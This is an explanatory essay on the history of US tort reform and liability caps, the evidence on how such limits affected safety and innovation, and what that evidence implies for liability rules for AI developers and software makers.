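In early 1975 a large insurer told doctors in northern California that their malpractice premiums would rise to several times their current level. Anaesthetists around San Francisco stopped all but emergency work in protest, and Governor Jerry Brown called the legislature into special session. The Medical Injury Compensation Reform Act, passed that September, limited noneconomic damages (compensation for pain and other nonfinancial losses) to $250,000. Patients could still recover all their medical costs and lost wages. The act also limited the share of an award that a patient's lawyer could keep.

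This kind of damages cap affects some patients much more than others. If a surgeon's mistake ends the career of someone earning $200,000 a year, the lost wages can total millions of dollars. A retired person with the same injury has no wages to recover, and $250,000 may be too little to attract a lawyer who has to pay expert witnesses and works for a share of the award. *The Rule of Law is Fragile* (Daniels and Martin, 2025) lists women, children, the elderly and low-paid workers among the people whose claims are mostly for noneconomic damages.

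The legislature did not link the $250,000 cap to inflation. By 2022, that amount bought about as much as $46,000 had in 1975, so inflation had made the cap much stricter.

### The insurance crisis of 1985 and 1986

Ten years later, the same problem hit almost every kind of business. Premiums for general liability insurance, which covers injuries from products and accidents on business premises, tripled in two years. The figures below come from *The National Implications of Liability Reforms for General Liability and Medical Malpractice* (Viscusi and Born, 1994). The loss ratio is insurers' losses divided by their premiums, so a ratio above 1 means that claims cost more than customers paid.

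| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability premiums | $6.5 billion | $11.5 billion | $19.4 billion |
| General liability loss ratio | 1.08 | 1.17 | 0.79 |
| Malpractice premiums | $2.4 billion | $3.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Malpractice loss ratio | 1.12 | 1.20 | 0.99 |

Some customers could not get insurance at all. Coney Island closed its Cyclone ride for a time, motels took out their diving boards, and towns shut playgrounds. *A Tale of Two Theories* (Kotula, 1987) reports that child-care centres became nearly uninsurable.

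Insurers blamed lawsuits, and in 1986 a working group of Reagan administration officials agreed, pointing out that product liability suits in federal courts had risen by 758% since 1974. The group wanted states to return to fault as the main basis of liability and to limit lawyers' fees. Kotula shows that the 758% figure proves little. Asbestos accounted for about 31% of the federal product suits filed in 1985. Federal courts hear only about 2% of civil cases, and filings in state courts had grown roughly in line with the population. Strict liability also did not seem to produce bigger awards. Among large product claims that insurers closed in 1985, the average payment was about $549,000 under strict liability and $560,000 under negligence.

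Consumer groups and trial lawyers blamed the insurers' own investing and pricing. An insurer collects premiums years before it pays claims, and it invests the money in between. If the gap is five years and the interest rate is 12%, each $100 of premiums grows to $176 before the claim falls due. At 7% it grows to only $140, so the insurer has to charge about a quarter more to cover the same claim. When interest rates were high in the early 1980s, insurers competed for money to invest by cutting prices, and when interest rates fell they had to raise prices again.

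Neither lower interest rates nor more lawsuits fully explains why liability premiums tripled in two years. A change in interest rates can't triple premiums, even if part of the increase made up for earlier underpricing, and the number of lawsuits did not triple. Car insurance premiums rose by 30% over the same period and home insurance premiums by 13%, which suggests that something about liability cover in particular worried insurers. Most plausibly, lower interest rates started the increase, and large, unpredictable claims, above all for asbestos, made it so steep.

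The insurers' recovery also began too early for the new state laws to explain it. The general liability loss ratio fell sharply in 1986, but the largest group of state laws limiting damages in general liability cases came in 1987. Based on the table, losses rose from about $13.5 billion to $15.3 billion in 1986, and the ratio improved because customers paid 69% more.

### Who ran the campaign

The American Council of Engineering Companies founded the American Tort Reform Association (ATRA) in 1986, and the American Medical Association joined soon afterwards, according to the association's *ATRA at a Glance*. Engineers and doctors buy a lot of liability insurance, so they had their own reasons to want tort law changed. Bigger companies soon supplied much of the money, although an early ATRA fundraising letter had described the association as "not a wealthy special-interest group". Tobacco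 companies set aside nearly $5.5 million for ATRA in 1995, more than half of its $10.2 million budget, according to industry documents cited in the *Fact Sheet* of the Center for Justice & Democracy, a consumer group that opposes ATRA.

A law limiting every product suit appealed to tobacco companies because it would protect cigarettes, which they could hardly ask a legislature to do directly. Doctors and engineers were also much better advocates for such a law than the tobacco companies were.

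Gottlieb and Doroshow (2026), in *Civil Justice Skewed*, describe the groups active today. The two run the Center for Justice & Democracy and are openly hostile to these groups, but most of their figures come from tax filings and lobbying disclosures. ATRA has shrunk, with revenue of $5.5 million in 2024. The US Chamber of Commerce set up its Institute for Legal Reform in 1998, and the institute had spent more than $490 million on federal lobbying by 2020, when the Chamber reabsorbed it. Chubb, an insurer, paid the institute $950,000 and ATRA $200,000 in 2024. The less visible Civil Justice Reform Group, whose board consists of company lawyers and senior staff, gave ATRA $24.2 million between 2007 and 2024.

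Much of the drafting went through the American Legislative Exchange Council, where state legislators pay $100 a year to belong and companies pay thousands. Companies help write model bills there, and legislators introduce them in their own states. ATRA's general counsel, Victor Schwartz, led the council's task force on civil justice. Model bills make it easy to trace a law's wording to an industry, but they are weaker evidence on whether the legislators who passed the law would otherwise have voted differently.

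ATRA also wanted the campaign to look local. In the early 1990s it worked with the public relations firm APCO to create state groups called Citizens Against Lawsuit Abuse. APCO was also working for Philip Morris on tort reform at the time.

### Lawsuit stories

Insurers had been advertising against large jury awards since at least 1953, when one group of companies bought space in *Life* and *The Saturday Evening Post*. In one advertisement, which pictured a shocked woman at a grocery checkout, they told readers that generous juries raised the price of everything she bought. During the 1986 crisis the Insurance Information Institute, a trade body, spent $6.5 million on a campaign that it expected to reach 90% of American adults. One of its advertisements had the headline "Even the Clergy Can't Escape the Lawsuit Crisis". Gottlieb and Doroshow report that when Congressman John LaFalce asked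 for the evidence, he found that insurers had not yet paid anything on a court judgment in any of the cases the advertisement was based on.

Some of the best-known stories were badly distorted. One described an overweight man with heart disease who won $1.75 million after having a heart attack while starting his lawnmower. The real plaintiff, Kotula writes, was a 32-year-old doctor with no history of heart trouble who had pulled the cord fifteen times. The jury found that the engine did not meet the manufacturer's own specifications, and the doctor later settled for less.

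Such publicity can lower awards even where no bill passes, because jurors see it too. Daniels and Martin quote a Texas injury lawyer who closed his practice after juries began awarding less and insurers' adjusters cut their offers to match. He blamed "propaganda" from insurers and big business. His account is weak evidence by itself, but the psychologist Valerie Hans, whose research on jurors they cite, found that belief in a litigation crisis was widespread and consistently influenced judgments in civil cases. Daniels and Martin are sympathetic to injury lawyers, and they wrote an earlier version of the chapter for a judges' forum held by an institute that trial lawyers founded.

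### What the states changed, and what their courts undid

*The Distribution of the Insurance Market Effects of Tort Liability Reforms* (Born and Viscusi, 1998) lists 32 states that limited damages in some way between 1985 and 1987. Eleven limited malpractice damages and 26 limited general liability damages, including five that did both. Most caps on compensation fell between $225,000 (Michigan) and $875,000 (New Hampshire).

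Caps were not the most common change, although they get the most attention. *What Drives Tort Reform Legislation?* (Deng and Zanjani, 2018) records when each state first adopted each of four kinds of limit in its general liability law. The last column shows how many states first adopted each kind in the 1980s.

| Change | Effect on an injured person | States |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on joint and several liability | Can no longer always collect the whole award from one of several responsible defendants | 27 |
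| Change to the collateral source rule | May receive less if their own insurance has already paid some of the bills | 15 |
| Cap on noneconomic damages | Receives no more than a fixed sum for pain and suffering | 11 |
| Cap on punitive damages | Receives no more than a fixed sum or multiple as punishment of the defendant | 10 |

Many of the caps did not last. State constitutions generally guarantee a jury trial in civil cases, and several courts reasoned that measuring the harm is part of the jury's job, which a legislature may not take away. Other courts relied on a constitutional right to a remedy or to equal treatment. The table shows what happened to seven caps on noneconomic damages.

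| State | Cap | State supreme court |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | $450,000 (1986) | Struck it down in 1987 |
| Kansas | $250,000, malpractice only (1986) | Struck it down in 1988 |
| Washington | Formula based on wages and life expectancy (1986) | Struck it down in 1989 |
| New Hampshire | $875,000 (1986) | Struck it down in 1991 |
| Alabama | $400,000, malpractice only (1987) | Struck it down in 1991 |
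| Maryland | $350,000 (1986) | Upheld it in 1992 |
| Oregon | $500,000 (1987) | Struck it down in 1999, then overruled that decision in 2016 |

The Washington ruling was worth about $1 million to one couple. Austin Sofie, a pipefitter, was dying of mesothelioma after working with asbestos. A jury awarded him and his wife a total of about $1.15 million for noneconomic harm, which the cap reduced to about $125,000. The court restored the jury's figure.

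Courts or legislatures undid 40 of 148 limits that states enacted between 1985 and 2005. An insurer that expects a court to strike down a cap has little reason to lower its prices when the cap passes, which makes the promised savings harder to deliver.

### Elections for judges

The US Supreme Court does not normally review how a state court interprets the state's constitution. Business groups that had lost in a state supreme court therefore had to change the constitution or the judges. In Texas, where the state supreme court had struck down a malpractice cap in 1988, voters narrowly approved a constitutional amendment in 2003 that allowed the legislature to set new caps.

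Ohio's supreme court struck down a broad package of limits on tort suits in 1999 by four votes to three. Business groups spent millions of dollars on advertisements against Alice Robie Resnick, the justice who had written the opinion, when she ran for re-election in 2000. She won, but later elections gave the court a different majority. The legislature passed new caps on damages, and the court upheld them in 2007.

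Business spending on judicial elections did not always preserve caps on damages. In 2004 two candidates for a seat on the Illinois supreme court raised more than $9 million between them, mostly from business interests on one side and injury lawyers on the other. Lloyd Karmeier, the candidate backed by business, won, but in 2010 the court struck down the state's cap on malpractice damages, with Karmeier dissenting.

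### The opposition, and its price

Injury lawyers were the best-funded opponents in most states, and consumer groups such as Ralph Nader's Public Citizen helped them. They also had support from legislators who were lawyers. In Congress, lawyers are about seven percentage points less likely than other members to vote for limits on liability, and the difference among state legislators is nearly as large. But Daniels and Martin think the injury lawyers' publicity never matched the other side's in scale or skill.

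California shows how strong the opposition could be and whose interests it served. In September 1987, lobbyists for lawyers, doctors, insurers and manufacturers agreed to a truce over dinner at a Sacramento restaurant and wrote the terms on a napkin. The resulting law protected makers of products that consumers know to be unsafe, including tobacco. Doctors kept the 1975 cap on the damages that the lawyers' clients could recover, and the lawyers got higher fees in malpractice cases. California removed the protection for tobacco companies ten years later.

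In 1988 insurers spent more than $60 million on a set of California ballot measures, one of which would have limited lawyers' fees. Voters rejected these measures and narrowly passed Proposition 103, a consumer group's rival measure that required insurers to cut their rates and get the state's approval for future increases. The biggest spender could still lose, at least when voters could choose directly between cheaper insurance and fewer lawsuits.

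### Why some states acted sooner

If insurers' lobbying was the main cause, states where insurers were strong should have acted first. Deng and Zanjani tested several explanations using the dates when states adopted the four limits in the table above, between 1971 and 2005. Their model estimates the chance that a state that has not yet adopted a limit will do so in a given year, and each feature of the state multiplies that chance by a fixed factor. For example, using invented numbers, if the usual chance is 4% a year and one-party government multiplies it by 1.5, the chance under one-party government is 6%.

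The strongest and most consistent predictor was the amount of litigation, which Deng and Zanjani measured by liability insurers' losses, the number of lawyers and the number of tort cases. Politics came next. States acted sooner if Republicans controlled the government, if a single party held both the legislature and the governorship, or if the state's Democrats were relatively conservative. The model also included the size of interest groups, but Deng and Zanjani do not single out the size of the insurance industry as a factor, so their evidence for the insurance lobby's influence is weaker than the usual story suggests.

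States with more lawyers passed these laws sooner, even though lawyers were the main opponents. The number of lawyers in a state seems to have reflected the amount of litigation there more than lawyers' political strength.

This evidence does not rule out insurer influence. The size of an industry is a poor measure of its effort, because national organisations can send money and model bills to a state with few insurers. Heavy losses, the strongest predictor, fit both explanations, because they give insurers a reason to lobby and legislators a reason to act. But Born and Viscusi found no consistent link between how unprofitable liability insurance was in a state and whether the state passed limits in the 1980s, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that legislators were mainly rescuing insurers.

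### Whether premiums fell

Supporters promised that limits on lawsuits would make insurance cheaper, and there is some evidence that they did for ordinary businesses. *The Effect of 1980s Tort Reform Legislation* (Viscusi, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 1993) compared states and found that the laws substantially affected both losses and premiums in general liability insurance, and that the 1986 laws were especially influential. The effect on malpractice insurance was much smaller.

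An effect of this kind makes premiums lower than they would otherwise have been, but they can still rise. In Born and Viscusi's data, the average malpractice insurer's premium income in a state rose by 46% between 1985 and 1991 while its losses fell by 5%. Premium income depends on both the price of a policy and the amount of cover sold, so it doesn't show what a given doctor paid.

Born and Viscusi also found that caps helped the least profitable malpractice insurers more than typical ones. A cap reduced losses by about 6 cents per dollar of premiums for the typical insurer, and by about 13 cents for one among the least profitable tenth. This fits their concern that caps might mostly rescue companies that were bad at choosing whom to insure. In a competitive market, higher profits should attract rivals and eventually lower prices. Consumer Watchdog's *Liability premiums did not drop after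 "tort reform"* (1994) argues that this never happened, even though insurers' expected payments to malpractice victims fell by 45% between 1985 and 1991.

Malpractice premiums jumped again in the early 2000s, and the American Medical Association campaigned for caps, arguing that doctors were retiring early or moving. In 2003 the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, confirmed that some patients, often in rural areas, had lost access to emergency surgery or maternity care, but it could not substantiate many of the other reported problems. Gottlieb and Doroshow say that the office found no such crisis, which is more one-sided than its report.

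More states passed caps during those years. *Did Tort Reforms Mitigate Crises in Medical Malpractice Insurance Markets?* (2019) concludes that this round may have reduced insurers' losses and raised their profits, but generally did not end the crisis. Insurers' payouts and defence costs dropped substantially after a state adopted a cap, but surveys of the prices they charged doctors between 1992 and 2017 show no meaningful fall in premiums over the next ten years. Some estimates from such surveys, however, put premiums 17% to 25% lower after a cap. The evidence that caps save insurers money is much stronger than the evidence that insurers pass most of the savings on to their customers.

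### New laws since 2022

California's cap stayed at $250,000 for 47 years. In 2014 voters refused by about two to one to raise it. In 2022 lawyers and patients' families had another measure ready for the ballot, and the doctors and insurers chose to negotiate. Under the resulting law, the cap rose in January 2023 to $350,000, or $500,000 if the patient died. It goes up every year until it reaches $750,000 and $1 million in 2033, and then rises by 2% a year. In 2026 it is $470,000 and $650,000. Even the 2033 amounts will be worth less than $250,000 was in 1975.

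In 2023 a Florida law cut the time for bringing most negligence suits from four years to two and barred people who are mostly to blame for their own injuries from recovering anything. Apartment building owners who take listed security measures are now presumed not liable for crimes on the premises. Milliman, an actuarial consultancy, credits the law with early results, including a fall in lawsuits over car windscreen repairs from 24,720 in the second quarter of 2023 to 2,613 a year later. But a separate Florida law in 2023 stopped motorists from signing windscreen claims over to repair shops, and those suits had little to do with injuries. Milliman also reports that Florida fell from second to tenth among the states for very large verdicts, but this compares a fourteen-year total with a single year, in which a few cases can move a state several places.

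The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, goes further and attributes companies' moves to the state largely to its changes to liability law. But Florida also has low taxes and warm winters, and the institute itself notes that companies consider taxes and wages too.

Georgia followed in 2025. Its supreme court had struck down a cap on malpractice damages in 2010, and the new law does not include one. Instead, it restricts lawyers' ability to suggest large sums for pain and suffering to the jury, lets jurors hear what insurers actually paid for medical treatment, and narrows property owners' liability for crimes committed by others. The American Tort Reform Association had claimed that excessive lawsuits cost each Georgian $1,415 a year.

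Uber, a newer funder, largely paid for a seven-figure advertising campaign in Georgia, according to an article that Gottlieb and Doroshow cite. By April 2026 it had also given $8.3 million to a committee that campaigned successfully for limits on crash claims in New York's state budget. Uber faces claims from road accidents in every state where it operates, so a single company now has enough at stake to pay for a whole campaign, much as Olson's theory would predict.

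The older organisations have not led the lobbying on AI. Gottlieb and Doroshow's survey covers AI under the technology industry, whose priorities include having federal law preempt, or displace, state rules and remedies on AI. OpenAI is a member of NetChoice, one of the industry's trade groups. The lobbying also has links to the older network. The Chamber of Commerce supported a proposed ten-year pause on state AI regulation in 2025, and a lawyer for OpenAI has served on the board of the Product Liability Advisory Council, which files court briefs on behalf of manufacturers. Makers of self-driving cars also want federal rules, and Gottlieb and Doroshow warn that most of the bills so far do not clearly preserve crash victims' right to sue under state law.

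AI companies already benefit from much of what the earlier campaign won. A state's general cap on punitive damages, or its limit on collecting a whole award from one defendant, also applies to AI developers. The limit on collection could matter a good deal when a developer and a deployer are both at fault and one cannot pay.

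## What liability limits did to safety and innovation

In the standard model of precaution, accidents increase when a legislature limits liability. Economists have tested this mostly by comparing American states. Some studies found more injuries after a limit, many found no change, and two of the best-known found fewer deaths or accidents.

### How the studies work, and what can go wrong

States changed their tort laws in different years, so researchers can compare trends in states that acted with trends in states that did not. Suppose one state caps damages and its accidental death rate falls from 20 to 18 per 100,000 people, while the rate in similar states without a cap falls from 19 to 18. The estimated effect of the cap is the extra fall of 1 per 100,000, or about 5%. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Studies covering many states and years make the same comparison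 with a regression, which accounts for lasting differences between states and any change that affected every state in the same year.

The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the new law. If a state's accident rate was already falling, any law it passed would look effective. Researchers can allow for a separate trend in each state, or check whether the apparent effect began before the law did. Legislatures also tend to pass several limits together, which makes it hard to tell which one had an effect. Viscusi and Born thought publicity about lawsuits might also have swayed courts in states that passed no limits. If so, the comparison states changed too, and the studies would understate the effect of limits.

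Economists have recently recognised another problem, which arises when states adopt a law in different years. The usual regression then also compares late adopters with states that acted earlier, as if the law had not affected the earlier states. If a law's effect grows over time, those comparisons can shrink the estimate or even reverse its sign. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reviews more than 100 findings on tort limits and health care, and notes that these studies rarely deal with the problem.

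Comparing states is also a poor way to study how caps affect product design. A company that sells one lawnmower in fifty states is unlikely to build a more dangerous version for the states with caps, so any effect on the design would appear in every state at once. State comparisons mainly detect changes in local behaviour by doctors, landlords and potential victims.

### Accidental deaths

*Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2007) has the most striking result in favour of limits. It estimates that the limits states adopted were associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths. The study used state accidental death rates from 1981 to 2000, excluding road deaths, and controlled for factors including income, unemployment, age, alcohol consumption and hospital beds.

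The study gives three reasons why less liability might save lives. Makers of medicines and safety equipment may lower their prices, so people buy more of them. Doctors and other suppliers who left because of insurance costs may return. And people who expect less compensation may be more careful. The data could not separate these explanations.

The total of 24,000 combines limits associated with fewer deaths and limits associated with more. The last column of the table gives Rubin and Shepherd's results when they allowed each state its own trend.

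| Limit | Change in accidental deaths, main estimate | With a separate trend for each state |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on noneconomic damages | −3.5% | −2.2% (borderline) |
| Higher standard of proof for punitive damages | −2.6% | No clear change |
| Limits on product liability | −3.8% | No clear change |
| Limits on interest for the period before judgment | −4.9% | No clear change |
| Award reduced by what the victim's own insurance paid | +4.7% | +3.6% |
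| Jury may hear what the victim's own insurance paid | +2.4% (borderline) | No clear change |

Most of the benefit disappears in the last column. The only clear result left is an increase in deaths where courts subtract a victim's insurance payments from the award. Rubin and Shepherd suggest that this limit differs from the others because some injurers then pay nothing. Allowing for trends can hide a real effect, since a law that works gradually looks like a trend. But an estimate of 24,000 lives saved is not very reliable if it depends so heavily on whether the analysis allows for trends.

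Some of the main estimates are also hard to believe. The largest reduction in accidental deaths, nearly 5%, was associated with rules about the interest that defendants owe on awards. It is difficult to see how such rules could prevent that many, especially when falls, poisonings and drownings made up about half of the deaths in the data.

The pattern for cars is different again. Rubin and Shepherd (2006), in *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths*, linked the liability limits that states passed between 1980 and 2000 to about 7,500 additional deaths. Subtracting insurance payments from awards was associated with fewer road deaths but more deaths of other kinds, while a higher standard of proof for punitive damages was associated with more road deaths and fewer of other kinds. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, describes the evidence from nearly a dozen studies of tort law and road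 accidents as mixed.

Even studies of the same limit and the same kind of harm disagree. *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2012) found that accidental deaths fell after states limited joint and several liability, the rule that lets a victim collect a whole award from one of several defendants. Rubin and Shepherd had found no clear effect. The 2012 result fits the idea that defendants are more careful when they pay only for their own mistakes, which Currie and MacLeod had already explored in a study of childbirth.

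### Births and hospital care

Currie and MacLeod's *First Do No Harm?* (2008) used records of millions of American births from 1989 to 2001. Most of the laws that changed in those years covered injuries of all kinds, so legislatures probably did not pass them in response to trends in obstetrics. Courts also struck down several limits, which let Currie and MacLeod study what happened when limits ended as well as when they began.

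Caps on noneconomic damages raised the rate of caesarean sections by about 5% and the rate of preventable complications by about 6%. Limits on joint and several liability reduced caesareans by about 7% and preventable complications by about 13%. The rate of complications that doctors can't prevent, such as breech births, did not change, which supports the view that the laws affected doctors' care. Neither kind of limit affected newborns' Apgar scores, a quick assessment of their condition.

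The two limits have opposite effects. A cap reduces what a doctor can owe for a mistake, which weakens the reason to be careful. Under joint and several liability, a patient injured by a careless doctor may collect from the hospital, and a careful doctor may have to pay for a nurse's mistake. Limiting that rule ties what doctors pay more closely to their own conduct, which gives them more reason to take care. About 60% of births in places with a cap also took place under a limit on joint liability, so a study that treats all such laws as "tort reform" could find no effect because their effects cancel out.

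Currie and MacLeod's explanation for the increase in caesareans is that doctors were already performing too many, and fear of a lawsuit had been holding the number down. Doctors had a financial reason to perform them, since the fee was about twice the fee for a normal delivery. Critics of malpractice law say the opposite, that doctors perform caesareans to avoid being sued.

Other researchers have not consistently confirmed these results. Yang, Studdert and Subramanian (2012), in *Does Tort Law Improve the Health of Newborns, or Miscarry?*, found no association between tort limits and poor birth outcomes. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that most findings on caps and birth outcomes show no effect. For limits on joint liability, they count six findings of better outcomes, three of no effect and none of worse outcomes.

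Doctors who treat active-duty patients on American military bases are immune from malpractice suits, which is an extreme form of liability limit. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, the economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found that this immunity reduced testing and hospital spending but found no evidence that it affected birth outcomes.

The strongest evidence that caps make medicine less safe comes from hospitals. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, studied five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005: Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas. After the caps, preventable injuries in those states' hospitals, such as an object left inside a patient after surgery, became more common relative to the trend in other states. A researcher told Medical Xpress (2022) that the most detailed work puts the increase at about 16%.

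Zabinski and Black's early draft reported that patient safety generally fell. The published version limits that conclusion to certain non-fatal injuries, and Courtemanche and Garuccio list the study as finding no effect on hospital deaths. With only five states, something else happening in two or three of them could also distort the estimate.

Most other studies of medical care found no association between the risk of being sued and the quality of care. This was the result in most of the 37 studies reviewed in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020). Of the 20 that looked at deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no association and five found limited evidence of one. An editorial published alongside the review, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), warns that mixing subtle legal changes with other measures of liability may have hidden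 real effects. It adds that doctors often don't fully understand the law, so they may not respond when it changes.

Courtemanche and Garuccio similarly conclude from the newer evidence that caps generally did not make patients worse off. A hospital association paid for their work, though they also describe the contrary findings. They acknowledge that a finding of "no effect" can mean either that there was no effect or that the data were too imprecise to detect one.

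Malpractice insurance is another reason not to apply the medical results to other industries. Insurers set a doctor's premium by specialty and area, not by the doctor's own record, and claims rarely exceed the doctor's cover. A cap therefore saves the insurer money but changes little for the doctor, apart from making a lawsuit less likely. A company that pays its own damages would have more reason to respond to a cap.

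The standard of care the law sets for doctors may affect quality more than the damages it makes them pay. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, found signs that treatment improved where states began to hold doctors to a higher standard, but found no deterioration after states capped damages. Courtemanche and Garuccio note that the improvement appeared in areas where care had been poor.

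### Pilots who could no longer sue

A liability limit changes how both makers and users behave, and comparisons between states measure only the combined effect. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) isolates the effect on users. The 1994 law on small aircraft ended the manufacturer's liability when a plane turned 18. The manufacturer had designed and built the plane long before then, so a sudden change in accidents at that age should come from how pilots and owners behave.

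According to Tabarrok's summary on Marginal Revolution, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), losing the right to sue reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6%. In a 2008 version of the study, Helland and Tabarrok put the reduction at about 11%, from roughly seven accidents a year per 1,000 aircraft. They found almost the same reduction among planes that turned 18 in the years after the law passed. When they tested a false passage date of 1987, the effect disappeared, as it should if the law was the cause.

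Pilots and owners retired old planes sooner, flew much less at night, filed more flight plans and were more likely to wear seat belts. Economists call the underlying problem moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when somebody else will bear part of the loss. The fall in night flying suggests that the chance of compensation influenced people even when their own lives were at risk. Some of the improvement in safety came from flying less, which was a loss to pilots.

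Holding the plane's design constant makes this study's result convincing, but it also prevents the study from measuring whether manufacturers design less safe planes when they expect their liability to end.

Liability may also have made flying more dangerous by keeping old planes in the air. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, estimated that an ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. They attribute the ageing to manufacturers' liability expenses, which rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and to the slump in sales that followed. If anything else contributed to the slump, liability caused only some of the extra accidents.

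### Research and new products

Industries have often argued that lawsuits discourage innovation. In theory, liability could either discourage or encourage it, because liability makes a new product riskier to sell but also increases the reward for inventing a safer one.

Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared large American companies in the 1980s and found that those with higher liability insurance costs generally spent more on research relative to their size. The relationship became negative only where liability costs were very high. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a company with a new and dangerous technology may have both a large research budget and expensive insurance.

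*Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) found that companies and inventors patented fewer medical devices after states limited doctors' liability. Their summary for the Cato Institute puts the fall at roughly 14% after caps on noneconomic damages. A doctor who is less worried about lawsuits has less reason to buy a device that prevents injuries, so there is less to gain from inventing one. The fall was largest in specialties where doctors were most likely to face claims.

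The clearest case of liability suppressing innovation involved suppliers of materials for medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and could afford to pay. Other suppliers of polymers and silicone concluded that they could be sued next. Because implants were a small part of their business, many stopped selling to implant makers of any kind.

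In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Galasso and Luo measured how this affected research on other implants, such as heart valves and artificial joints. After 1990, patenting of these implants fell by 36% compared with other medical devices. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. That points to the shortage of materials as the cause, because a general loss of confidence in implants would have affected both groups similarly. The suppliers' own patenting did not fall.

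The 1998 law on implant materials protected suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implant, but implant makers remained liable. Galasso and Luo found that patenting recovered gradually, beginning four to five years later. They present this as an illustration, not a precise estimate of the law's effect, but it is still the best evidence that a narrow liability shield can help innovation.

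Lawsuits against the makers had a different effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) studied 45 large device companies between 1995 and 2020. While a major group of lawsuits over a type of device was under way, the companies being sued were about 40% less likely to apply to the Food and Drug Administration for approval of a new device of that type. Each group of lawsuits took about seven years on average. The decline didn't spread to other types of device, and it ended soon after the litigation did. Galasso and Luo found no slowdown in the companies' patenting.

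Part of the delay may be tactical. Lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because the change could suggest that the original was defective. Liability seems to have delayed new devices but also made them safer. Those introduced during and after litigation were less likely than earlier ones to be involved in reported deaths and injuries, and the companies filed more safety-related patents.

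The availability of public reports about a device significantly affected how likely companies were to face these lawsuits. The regulator normally publishes reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions, but between 1999 and 2019 it kept some reports on about 100 types of device in a database that the public couldn't see. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal law preempts many state-law claims over devices that have passed the regulator's strictest review, and litigation over those devices fell.

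### Which findings could apply to AI

The implant case is the closest parallel to an AI developer that sells one general-purpose model to many businesses. Galasso and Luo mention AI and robotics as fields where suppliers might also withdraw, because the harm is hard to predict and many of the businesses using the technology are start-ups that could go bankrupt. A developer that earned little from medical customers might refuse to serve them if it were liable for all their failures. But DuPont supplied a raw material, while an AI developer largely determines how its model behaves. Shielding the developer from liability would remove an incentive to make the model safer, so the 1998 law is a weak precedent for doing so.

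The results on joint and several liability also matter for AI, because a developer and a deployer may both contribute to an injury. Making each pay only for its own share could encourage both to be careful, as it seems to have done in maternity wards. But hospitals and insured doctors can usually pay their shares. If a deployer can't, the developer has less reason under this rule to be selective about its customers.

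The device evidence suggests that rules on reporting AI incidents could change developers' exposure to lawsuits even if tort law stayed the same. If injured people can't find out that a system has harmed others, they are less likely to sue and have less evidence if they do.

The aircraft result applies only to people who can protect themselves. A lawyer can check the cases that an AI system cites, and might check more carefully if they couldn't sue the developer. A pedestrian in front of a self-driving car has much less control, and the customers of a bank that suffers an AI-assisted cyberattack have almost none. Helland and Tabarrok argue that, for products in general, users' carelessness matters little when they have few ways to prevent accidents. In such cases, shielding developers from liability would weaken their incentive to prevent harm without prompting more care from the victims.

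None of these studies can measure how liability affects rare disasters. They cover births, hospital injuries and small-plane accidents, which happen often enough for researchers to compare their rates. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a liability shield doubles that chance to 2%. The chance of going twenty years without a catastrophe would be 82% without the shield and 67% with it. Because that outcome is likely either way, it would not show that the shield was harmless. A developer may also release the same model in every state, which would leave researchers without an unaffected state for comparison.

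## How software makers came to bear little liability, 1980 to 2026

In the United States, a business that loses money when software fails can seldom recover much more than it paid for the program, although no general statute exempts software makers from liability. The rules that limit recovery come mostly from contract law and court decisions, and many of them are older than the software industry. When the industry sought more protection in the late 1990s, it got a temporary federal law and a permanent law in only two states.

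### What a software licence takes away

Most customers who pay for software get a licence to use it on the maker's terms rather than ownership of it. Under a typical licence, the maker disclaims any warranty that the program will work, excludes liability for some kinds of loss and caps it for the rest, often at the price of the software.

These terms rely on the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that nearly every state had adopted by the late 1960s. Under the code, a merchant who sells goods automatically promises that they are fit for ordinary use, but can cancel the promise by including a conspicuous disclaimer or selling the goods "as is". The merchant can also exclude consequential damages, which cover losses that follow from a failure, such as profits a factory loses while its computer is down. Excluding damages for bodily injury from consumer goods is presumptively unfair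 under the code, but excluding commercial losses is not. Courts have applied these rules to much software, directly or by analogy.

In an early case, a customer recovered damages for breach of warranty but not for consequential losses. Chatlos Systems, a manufacturer, bought a $46,020 computer system from NCR, and several of the promised functions never worked properly. The trial judge awarded about $57,000 for breach of warranty and $64,000 for consequential losses. In 1980 a federal appeals court threw out the award for consequential losses because the contract excluded them, even though NCR had failed to repair the system. The courts later raised the warranty award to about $202,000, the difference in value between the system NCR had promised and the one it delivered. A licence with no warranty, or with a cap at the purchase price, would have prevented that award too.

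Until the 1990s it was unclear whether terms inside a box bound the buyer. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a disclaimer printed on a software package, because the buyer and seller had already agreed on the sale by telephone. Another appeals court took the opposite approach in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a dispute over a database of telephone listings. Judge Frank Easterbrook held that buyers accept the licence if they use the software after having a chance to read the terms and return the product. Many courts have followed that ruling.

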